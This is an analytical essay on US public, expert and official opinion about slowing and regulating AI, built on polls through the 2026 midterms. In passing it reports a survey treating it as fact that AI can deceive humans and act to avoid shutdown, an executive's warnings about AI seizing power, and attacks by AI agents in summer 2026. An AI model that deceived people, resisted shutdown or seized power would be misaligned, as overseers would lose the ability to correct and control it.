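In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown in AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third took neither side. The majority in favor of a slowdown was smaller than the one that says AI is developing too fast.

Support for slowing down looks much higher when a pollster presents carelessness as the alternative. In May 2025, 77% of 2,123 adults in the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The other 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Few people will choose errors, so the result reflects a desire for good products more than a desire for AI to arrive later. Even so, 37% of millennials chose speed, compared with 9% of baby boomers.

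Fox News offered a similar choice to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox described the first group as supporters of "a slower pace", though a voter could want developers to be careful without wanting them to slow down.

People can want AI developed carefully without wanting the government to require it. When the same voters chose who should oversee AI, 28% named the technology industry, 24% named Congress, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. So at least about 18% must have wanted careful development without putting any part of government in charge.

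Differences by age also suggest that urgency and caution are different attitudes. In the December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor the careful approach, but in May, only 69% of the younger group called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of the older group. This pattern may not be reliable, because the age groups in polls of a thousand people are small and Fox's own January poll found older voters more likely to say AI was moving too fast.

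The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey provides a rare check on acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a survey asks. In the survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the institute instead asked whether respondents opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. If respondents had no neutral option, 29% were opposed under the first wording, 8 points fewer. Averaging the two versions would put support at 67%, so acquiescence inflated the result somewhat but doesn't account for the majority.

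### Pauses and bans

In a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few supported. But in other polls, majorities have supported a pause or a ban, usually on a particular kind of AI or until a condition is met.

The most detailed of these comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that led the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

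That 64% includes about 30% who chose "never", according to the full results in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The remaining 34% or so would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety. So a majority wants developers to stop for now, but fewer than a third want a permanent ban. For "expert-level" AI, which works as well as skilled professionals on many tasks, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety.

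The institute says its poll shows only 5% support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% wanted developers to build the technology "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. In the detailed results, 17% chose one of these two answers for expert-level AI and 16% did for superhuman AI, but the same document's summary gives support for expert-level AI as just under one in ten.

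Some respondents also supported two policies that can't be carried out at the same time. In a separate set of questions, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted restraint in general, or a pause followed by slow development.

The institute reports that people who know more about AI want stronger safeguards. But its knowledge test marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things have an obvious reason to want safeguards, so the test partly measured concern. The link doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them more cautious.

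The survey also gave respondents a short briefing before asking their opinions. They read that companies intended to build superhuman AI, that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI might take only weeks or months, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits. Most people have never considered the question, so they needed some description of it, but the results show the opinions of people who had just read this briefing.

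Majorities of Americans already supported bans in 2023, when the Sentience Institute found 63% support for banning AI smarter than humans and 69% support for a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording that year and found less support for a pause. Respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey also supported banning other unfamiliar technologies, with 70% in favor of a global ban on sentient AI and 72% in favor of a ban on robot-human hybrids. The institute suggests that a general sense that advanced AI is risky may explain some of this support. If so, support for banning superintelligence may reflect unease about strange technology as much as any specific fear of losing control.

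Support for a ban also falls sharply when guardrails are the alternative, as the AI Policy Institute's forced choices showed.

### When China or medicine comes up

Most people in these polls still favor caution when the question mentions China. In Fox's December question, staying ahead of China was the stated reason to go fast, but four in five voters chose the careful approach. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe development ahead of leading the world. Stopping AI completely, however, doesn't have majority support.

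Some people become more supportive of developing AI quickly when they consider competition with China. An older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Even after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, only 33% said yes. The project calls this a 14% increase. If that means percentage points, 19% had said yes the first time.

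Polls that ask only about the contest with China make Americans sound much more eager to race. In a November 2025 poll by the industry group TechNet, 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI and might threaten American security (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). But concern about a rival doesn't show how much risk people would accept to beat it. In June 2026, 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all (Pew Research Center, 2026). AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, compared with the eight in ten who said the same of human control.

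CBS News' respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Those goals are hard to combine without a long lead, and few Americans think their country has any lead. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey conducted from June 22 to 28, only 12% said the United States is ahead of China in AI, while 36% said China is ahead, 18% said the two are equal and 33% weren't sure.

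An agreement to slow down both countries would be another way to reconcile slowing AI with staying ahead of China, but 74% of respondents in the America's New Majority Project poll didn't trust China's Communist Party to keep one. Many people have probably never had to reconcile these two goals. Pollsters could better test this by asking whether people would still support a slowdown if China refused to join. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in 2023, and most respondents still wanted limits on powerful models.

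Medical benefits weaken the case for stopping AI development entirely more than the case for delaying it. CBS News cites hopes for scientific and medical discoveries as one reason so few people want to end AI development. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 60% for competing with other countries. But 57% still wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it. The survey also listed risks, so it can't isolate the effect of mentioning cures. An experiment could do so by mentioning cures to a random half of respondents.

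### Before harm, after harm, or too late

Very few polls ask directly whether governments should regulate AI before or after it does harm. The best is a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from July 30 to August 7, 2025, and reported in full in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey described one approach in which the government acts only after a product has harmed people, and another in which it steps in beforehand, as it does when it requires tests of new medicines.

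Respondents then considered a proposal to test AI programs before anyone used them for important decisions in areas such as health care, lending, hiring and electricity supply. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against.

| Argument about testing before use | Very convincing (%) | Convincing in total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For: the government shouldn't just react after harm | 39 | 83 |
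| For: caution is better than cleaning up a huge mess later | 40 | 84 |
| Against: the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 20 | 60 |
| Against: industry can deal with the risks faster than government | 22 | 64 |

At the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. This is good evidence that Americans in both parties will accept prevention after hearing arguments against it, including that it would slow innovation and deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

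The 79% support for the proposal is weaker evidence that people think rules must come early. At least 43% found both the argument against waiting for harm and the argument for waiting convincing (83 + 60 − 100 = 43), and respondents never had to choose between the two general approaches. Support for letting the government audit AI programs already in use was 78%, which suggests that people want checks at every stage. Respondents came from opt-in panels. The proposal also concerned familiar harms, such as biased lending and wrongly refused medical care, so the 79% can't be read as a view on catastrophic risk.

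Two of the survey's ten arguments covered parts of the case for early rules. One, which 84% found convincing, was that AI errors had already done irreversible harm, such as false accusations of fraud that led to evictions. The other was that more caution with the internet and social media might have avoided some of today's problems. But the survey did not include the argument that regulation gets harder as people come to depend on AI or as the industry gains political power.

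Pollsters seem not to have asked Americans whether it is already too late to regulate AI. The closest evidence is from the Future of Life Institute survey, in which 75% thought someone would develop expert-level AI and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. About half expected superhuman AI within five years. People who expect these systems could still think a good law would make AI safer, so their answers don't show that they have given up on regulation.

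Some people sound resigned. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a New Mexico Republican in the same article, also thought AI would keep progressing once it was under way, but its speed didn't bother her.

The polls therefore don't show that citizens share Hinton's sense that time to regulate AI is running out. Most Americans want safety tests before release and call regulation urgent, in line with the argument for early rules, but they could want both simply because they dislike what AI is doing now. To find out, a pollster could ask whether AI will be easier or harder to regulate in five years, and then ask those who say "harder" why.

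## Where experts, officials and company leaders differ from the public

American AI experts are generally more optimistic than Hinton. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet both groups worried more about too little government regulation than about too much.

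### More hopeful, but still in favor of regulation

Pew surveyed AI experts between August and October 2024, finding them among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It surveyed the public in August 2024, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Nobody knows the make-up of AI experts as a whole, so Pew couldn't weight the answers of those it surveyed, and the results describe only the experts who responded. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller comparison.

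| Answer | AI experts (%) | US adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76 | 24 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55 | 55 |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough | 56 | about 60 |
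| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53 | 62 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

Twenty-one percent of experts were unsure about regulation, compared with 16% of the public. Among those who took a side, about seven in ten in each group feared that rules would be too weak. One expert at a nonprofit told Pew that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but also called the lack of guardrails "wild".

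The large share of men among the experts explains only part of the gap in optimism. 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would be about 50%, still three times the public's. Experts may be more hopeful because they understand AI better or because they earn their living from it, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

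Experts' trust in companies varies with where they work. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies and 59% of the public. The two groups of experts had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Their difference over companies could come from inside knowledge of how companies behave or from loyalty to an employer.

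The survey is weak evidence of views on catastrophic risk because the worries in the comparison are mostly everyday ones, such as impersonation, misuse of personal data and biased decisions. An expert who wants stronger rules against fake videos may still dismiss the risk of extinction from AI.

### A survey about conscious machines

US adults were much more likely than AI researchers to support immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel. In a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of the public supported immediate regulation, while 41% of researchers supported it and 40% opposed it.

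Hardly any of the researchers thought such a system was likely to exist yet. Their median estimate of the chance was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Someone could therefore oppose immediate regulation of conscious AI because they think there is nothing to regulate yet, and still want safety tests for the frontier models that companies sell today. It was also unclear whether people wanted regulation to protect humans from conscious machines, to protect the machines from humans, or to stop companies from pretending that a chatbot has feelings.

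Other answers suggest that researchers and the public disagree more about timing and severity than about whether government has a role. Most researchers (78%) and most of the public (70%) rejected the view that governments should never regulate conscious AI. Majorities of both groups (68% of researchers and 85% of the public) also wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. But only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build conscious AI, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed.

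Each person answered a random seven of the 14 statements about developers, governments and risks, so each percentage comes from about half of the sample. A 25-point gap is still far too large to be due to chance. It fits the broader pattern of the public being more cautious than people who work on AI, but these percentages don't measure views on AI in general.

### Education, income and preferences in seven countries

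Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment allows a comparison outside the United States. Its "elites" are people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, not officials. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in the seven countries combined, these people preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and government over technology firms more strongly. They didn't differ significantly on national or international rules.

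Support for AI regulation also rose with education and income, which doesn't fit the idea that well-off people simply want AI companies left alone. Perhaps they have more to gain from innovation, and so are less willing to give it up for safety, but are also more confident that public agencies can do their job.

### What surveys of officials found

Local officials in the United States became much more supportive of AI regulation after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties.

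Officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022 they were about evenly split on AI's overall effect by 2100, with 37% expecting a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Hatz and colleagues can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes, but it is the obvious explanation because it brought AI to the attention of officials in both parties at once.

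Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed much more over policy. National polls in 2026 found the same pattern among the public. Among officials, 52% said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they felt adequately informed. The results for officials are several years old and exclude state and federal lawmakers, so they show early opinion and can't be used to predict current votes.

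State legislators showed a similar split earlier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In that survey, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

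Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The finding of "no significant difference" between the parties on urgency also doesn't rule out a gap, because in a sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a difference of up to roughly 17 points could be due to chance.

Among congressional aides, who help write federal laws, 57% of those surveyed by CNCT Capitol Pulse wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). The two parties' aides gave almost identical answers, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, and 37% of all aides wanted only federal regulation. Aides may favor federal power more than voters do, since only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll chose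 to bar states from regulating AI, though the two surveys offered different options.

Federal officials also increasingly use AI to form their views. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Among the public, heavy AI users are more hopeful about it than non-users. If the same is true of officials, growing use could widen the gap between them and worried voters. However, the Penta figures don't show what these officials think of regulation.

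### Party lines in Congress

Members of Congress are more sharply divided by party than their voters are. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from 256 members in 2026 and classified each member as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

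Mathur calls her method subjective, and it exaggerates the division by treating compatible positions as opposites. Sponsoring a bill for AI safeguards usually counted as "critical" and wanting easier permits for AI infrastructure counted as "positive", but a member could want both. More than half of Congress also had no classification, and members who speak about AI may have stronger views than those who don't. No Republican she interviewed wanted to abolish all regulation.

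When Mathur told members how she had classified them, a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". Anxious press staff told her the label was an oversimplification. The members' reluctance to be called critical is surprising given how pessimistic the public is about AI. They may worry about donors or about looking hostile to business, or they may not realise how widespread that pessimism is.

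To find out whether officials misjudge public opinion, researchers would need to ask legislators what share of their constituents supports a particular rule, then compare the estimates with polls of the same districts. Surveys of officials' own views can't show this. The comparison would help distinguish officials who knowingly vote against their constituents' views from those who wrongly believe voters agree with them.

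Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff also studied four state laws to see how AI becomes a partisan issue. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsor proposed rules for software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, which led to an argument about race. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the one opening the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

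A 2021 Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI centered on discrimination against protected groups. Insurance companies testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support, even though it was stricter. Six academics had testified in its favor, and the debate covered several risks, not only race.

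Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when the problem seems new, the rule is mild and academics argue for it. Parties divide when a bill connects AI to an existing dispute or gives the government stronger powers. By that reasoning, concern about loss of control should be relatively bipartisan, since neither party has an established position on it, while a proposal for a licensing agency should be more divisive. But the researchers studied only laws that passed, so they may have missed mild, academic-backed bills that failed.

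### September 2026

After Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, the dispute no longer followed the usual lines between industry and its critics or between left and right. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, said they had not gone far enough. Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* reports that he compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver needed to brake, not just slow down. He wanted a pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China.

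On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Both attacked the power of technology executives, but they agreed on little else. Sanders hoped Trump would negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. Bannon wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). "We're not doomers," Bannon said. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

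This alliance could block some measures more easily than pass a law. Sanders would presumably vote against a bill that let AI companies operate without restrictions, and Bannon could urge Republicans in Congress to do the same. But a treaty requires some trust in China and a way to check compliance, and Bannon's plan to cut ties would make both harder to establish.

Trump rejected the calls. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but thought companies should police safety themselves. He said that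 if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (WKAR).

Other lawmakers were more willing to act. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found members of both parties proposing policies as concern grew that developers could lose control of frontier models. The summer's attacks therefore seem to have changed the discussion in Congress more than the public's belief in the danger. One reason may be that a majority of voters already thought AI could endanger humankind, so legislators' views could change more.

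### Are company leaders sincere?

Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for months before the attack on Hugging Face. In a 19,000-word essay in January 2026, he called disaster plausible and described the risks of AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals building biological weapons. He mentioned controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules as responses (Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the essay).

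Quartz wrote that the essay also reads as a "positioning statement", and there are good reasons for suspicion. Export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Transparency rules cost a large company relatively little. A slower pace for the whole industry would help the leading companies keep their lead. Saying that a product could overturn civilization can also advertise how capable it is.

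On the other side, Amodei's message has been consistent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from before his September call, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. So he didn't invent his concern about the pace to distract from the summer's bad publicity. Consistency alone proves little, because a company can repeat a useful message for years. His description of the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap" is stronger evidence, because it is an awkward thing for someone seeking investment to say. In September he also asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and they could find things that embarrass Anthropic.

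Staff and other insiders also put pressure on company leaders. WKAR lists their warnings among the reasons the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Chief executives who respond to such pressure may share the concern, want to keep valuable employees, or both.

Company leaders can sincerely want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone, so continuing to build what they call dangerous, the most common reason they are accused of hypocrisy, doesn't show that they are insincere. Suppose two companies each value racing while the other slows at 4, both slowing at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing while the other races at 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer an enforceable agreement that gave them 3.

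The example shows how a sincere leader could keep building AI, but an insincere one would do the same. The leader's response to a proposed binding rule would be better evidence. A leader who wants an enforceable agreement should support a law that also constrains their own company, rather than prefer voluntary promises as someone seeking publicity should.

Whether executives are sincere matters less for policy than for their reputations, because sincere and self-interested people can both be right or wrong about a danger. Sanders doesn't trust the executives, but he treats their warnings as an admission. He argues that if they say they are losing control, society shouldn't let them carry on. Knowing the executives' interests is most useful for judging the details of their proposals, such as whether a rule would burden new competitors more than their own companies.

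### Do leaders shape opinion, or follow it?

An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or party that people use to form an opinion. Few voters have time to study a bill on AI testing, so a Republican who trusts Trump can rely on his position instead. If cues drive opinion on AI, views should change after leaders speak, mostly among their followers. If opinion formed first, it should persist even when leaders disagree with it.

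General worry about AI predated the party leaders' dispute. Most Americans already wanted AI to be carefully managed in 2018, and by 2023 most thought it could threaten civilization. Sanders told NBC News in November 2025 that he saw "growing awareness" but that Congress was moving far too slowly, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). That same week, Trump demanded a single federal standard and attacked overregulation by the states. The timing shows only that party leaders didn't start the worry, because experts and technology executives had also warned the public earlier.

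Republican voters have also disagreed with their president. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opposed regulating AI programs. In a survey that began days later, majorities of both parties supported five proposals for such regulation (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor testing AI before use. Many respondents may not have heard of the plan, in which case it couldn't have influenced their answers.

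Cues may matter more for questions about what the government should do. The table shows the party gaps in surveys of the public and of local officials.

| Group and date | View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2022 (Hatz and colleagues) | The government should regulate AI | 75 | 43 | 32 |
| Local officials, 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | The government should regulate AI | 84 | 68 | 16 |
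| Adults, August 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Regulation will not go far enough | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Adults, 2025 (CHIP50) | Federal rules will not go far enough | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Adults, June–July 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | The government has done too little | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Voters, October 2026 (Reuters/Ipsos) | Support stricter regulation | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| Adults, May–June 2026 (YouGov) | AI is advancing too fast | 71 | 66 | 5 |
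| Adults, September 2026 (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for cues, since the gap grew mainly because a smaller share of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. But the pollster also changed, and AP-NORC was already halfway through its interviews when Trump made his remark about brakes, so any effect he had on most of its respondents must have come from his earlier statements.

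The larger gaps on regulation in 2026 may partly reflect loyalty to Trump, since people who say the government has done too little are criticizing his administration. But loyalty to a president can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to worry about weak regulation in August 2024, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president.

The older surveys of officials suggest another cause, a general disagreement about the size of government. In 2022, long before the September dispute, Democratic local officials were 32 points more likely than Republicans to want AI regulation, and Democratic state legislators favored formal rules much more strongly than Republican ones. The disagreement about government would produce those gaps without any signal about AI. The Republican officials who changed their minds in 2023 did so after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests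 that an event can temporarily outweigh that disagreement.

Political leaders may have had more influence on Congress than on voters. In 2024, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force jointly backed 85 recommendations on AI. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative, later told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Members of Congress know Trump's position and need his supporters' votes, while an ordinary Republican voter may never hear what he thinks of a testing requirement.

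A leader who disagrees with the public may not need to change many people's minds to get their way. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports it, and for whom the cost of persuasion rises with the share of the public moved. Suppose getting their way is worth 1 to the leader, and moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². If 64% support a rule that the leader opposes, reducing support to 50% costs 0.49, so it is worthwhile. If 78% support it, the cost is 1.96, which is more than the leader would gain. If better persuasion tools, including AI, cut the cost to 10*x*², reducing support from 78% to 50% costs only 0.78 and becomes worthwhile.

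The model describes an incentive, but it doesn't show that any leader has acted on it. It is also harder to apply when leaders on the same side disagree. Republicans have heard Trump and Johnson resist a slowdown, and have also heard Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley attack the AI companies. Someone who relies on party figures could find support for either view, so Republican majorities for regulation are not strong evidence against the influence of party cues.

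## How much AI counts with voters, and the 2026 US midterms

Two-thirds of voters in the November 3, 2026 elections said AI will harm society more than it will help, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit (2026). But few seem to have considered AI the main issue. Asked to name the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to Newsbeast's *Δημοσκόπηση AP*, a Greek report on the Associated Press (AP) Voter Poll. The remaining three in ten or so chose among all other issues, including crime, health care and immigration.

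### Why a popular view can move few votes

An opinion on AI can change someone's vote only if the candidates differ on AI, the voter knows they do, and the voter cares enough to switch candidates. For most people who want stricter rules for AI, at least one of these conditions probably isn't met.

A small group that cares a great deal about an issue can affect an election more than a large group that cares a little. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters want stricter AI rules and 300 don't, and that AI would decide the votes of only 4% of the first group (28 people) but 20% of the second (60 people). If half of the 28 and half of the 60 already prefer the candidate who agrees with them on AI, 14 people switch to the candidate who supports stricter rules and 30 switch away. That candidate loses a net 16 votes, even though 70% of voters want stricter rules.

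Researchers measure how much an issue matters to people (its salience) separately from their opinions on it. They can ask people to name the most important problem, have them rank or rate a list of issues, look at what people search for online, or ask voters what influenced them. These methods give very different results for AI.

### Rankings and search data

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

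Such a ranking can understate how much AI matters. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may choose "unemployment", and a parent worried about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot may choose "mental health". In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as part of an economic and social system that already works against them. That would explain why poorer respondents worried more about AI, though they may also hold jobs that are easier to automate.

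Search data measure public interest without relying on survey questions. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Statement on AI Risk, the 2023 open letter for a pause and the British government's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These figures miss anyone who used other search terms or read the news without searching for more. Still, the timing suggests that the reported suicides led more people to look for information about regulation than three years of warnings about extinction had.

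AI also ranks well below the cost of living in newer American polls. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults and a Gallup poll of registered voters, both from October 2026. The table lists them with the exit polls and *The Argument*'s poll from May and June. "Data centers" marks questions about the computing sites rather than AI in general.

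| Poll | What people were asked | AI (%) | Other issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, May–June | Their top two issues | 6 | – |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | Whether the issue was among the most important to their vote | 35 | Economy 85, cost of living 84, health care 69, Iran war 64 |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | Whether the issue was extremely important to their vote | 30 (data centers) | Iran 47 |
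| Exit poll, in CBS News | Whether the issue was a major factor in their vote | Over 50 (data centers) | Cost of living and government corruption about 90 each |

The share rises from 6% to more than half mainly because the later questions are easier to say yes to. Respondents could name only two top issues, but they could call any number of issues important. The five AP-NORC figures add up to 337%, so respondents on average called more than three of the five issues important. AI may also have become more important to voters after the summer's attacks by AI agents, which came between the first poll and the others, but comparing the polls can't show this because they asked different questions.

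The order of the issues is more reliable than the percentages. AI came last among the AP-NORC issues that EconoTimes lists, 29 points behind the war in Iran. Still, about a third of adults said AI mattered to their vote, which is high for a subject that hardly featured in earlier American elections.

### What the exit polls can show

Exit polls question people who have voted, either as they leave polling places or, if they vote early, in the weeks before. Several news organisations published results in November, probably all from one survey. CBS News (2025) explained a year earlier that the research company SSRS ran its voter poll for CBS, ABC, AP, CNN, Fox News and NBC. The sample sizes suggest this arrangement continued. AP's early reports described about 80,000 voters (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)), and the table in ABC News' *Voter Polls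 for 2026 US House Election* (2026) has 79,541 answers to its first question. NBC's two-thirds figure and the CBS report that most voters see AI as harmful are therefore probably not independent findings.

The two-thirds figure measures only the direction of opinion, so a voter who expects AI to make children lazy is counted the same as one who expects it to kill everyone. In October, a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found that 57% of adults considered AI bad for society, but only 17% called it extremely bad (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

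The finding that more than half of voters called AI data centers a major factor is harder to interpret, because their answers could reflect views about AI or about the buildings. One voter might use a chatbot every day but object to the noise of a data center, while another might have no data center nearby but want to slow AI down. Someone who wants a data center for the tax revenue could also call it a major factor, but there can't have been many such voters, because CBS found that big majorities opposed having one in their community.

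Attitudes to AI and to data centers are correlated. CBS News reports that voters who saw AI as harmful opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This doesn't show which attitude came first. People may dislike data centers because they dislike AI, or a dispute over a local data center may have turned them against AI in general.

Voters also readily call an issue a "major factor". About nine in ten said this of government corruption, but only a little more than half called it "crucial", according to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026). If the share for data centers fell in proportion, roughly three in ten voters would have called them crucial, close to Gallup's 30%. People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. A Democrat who decided in January to vote against Trump's party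 could sincerely call data centers a major factor in November.

### Where people's objections to data centers come from

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed having one built in their community. The most common objection, raised by 28% of respondents, was about the environment, especially water. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of them came closest to a worry about catastrophe, wanting AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

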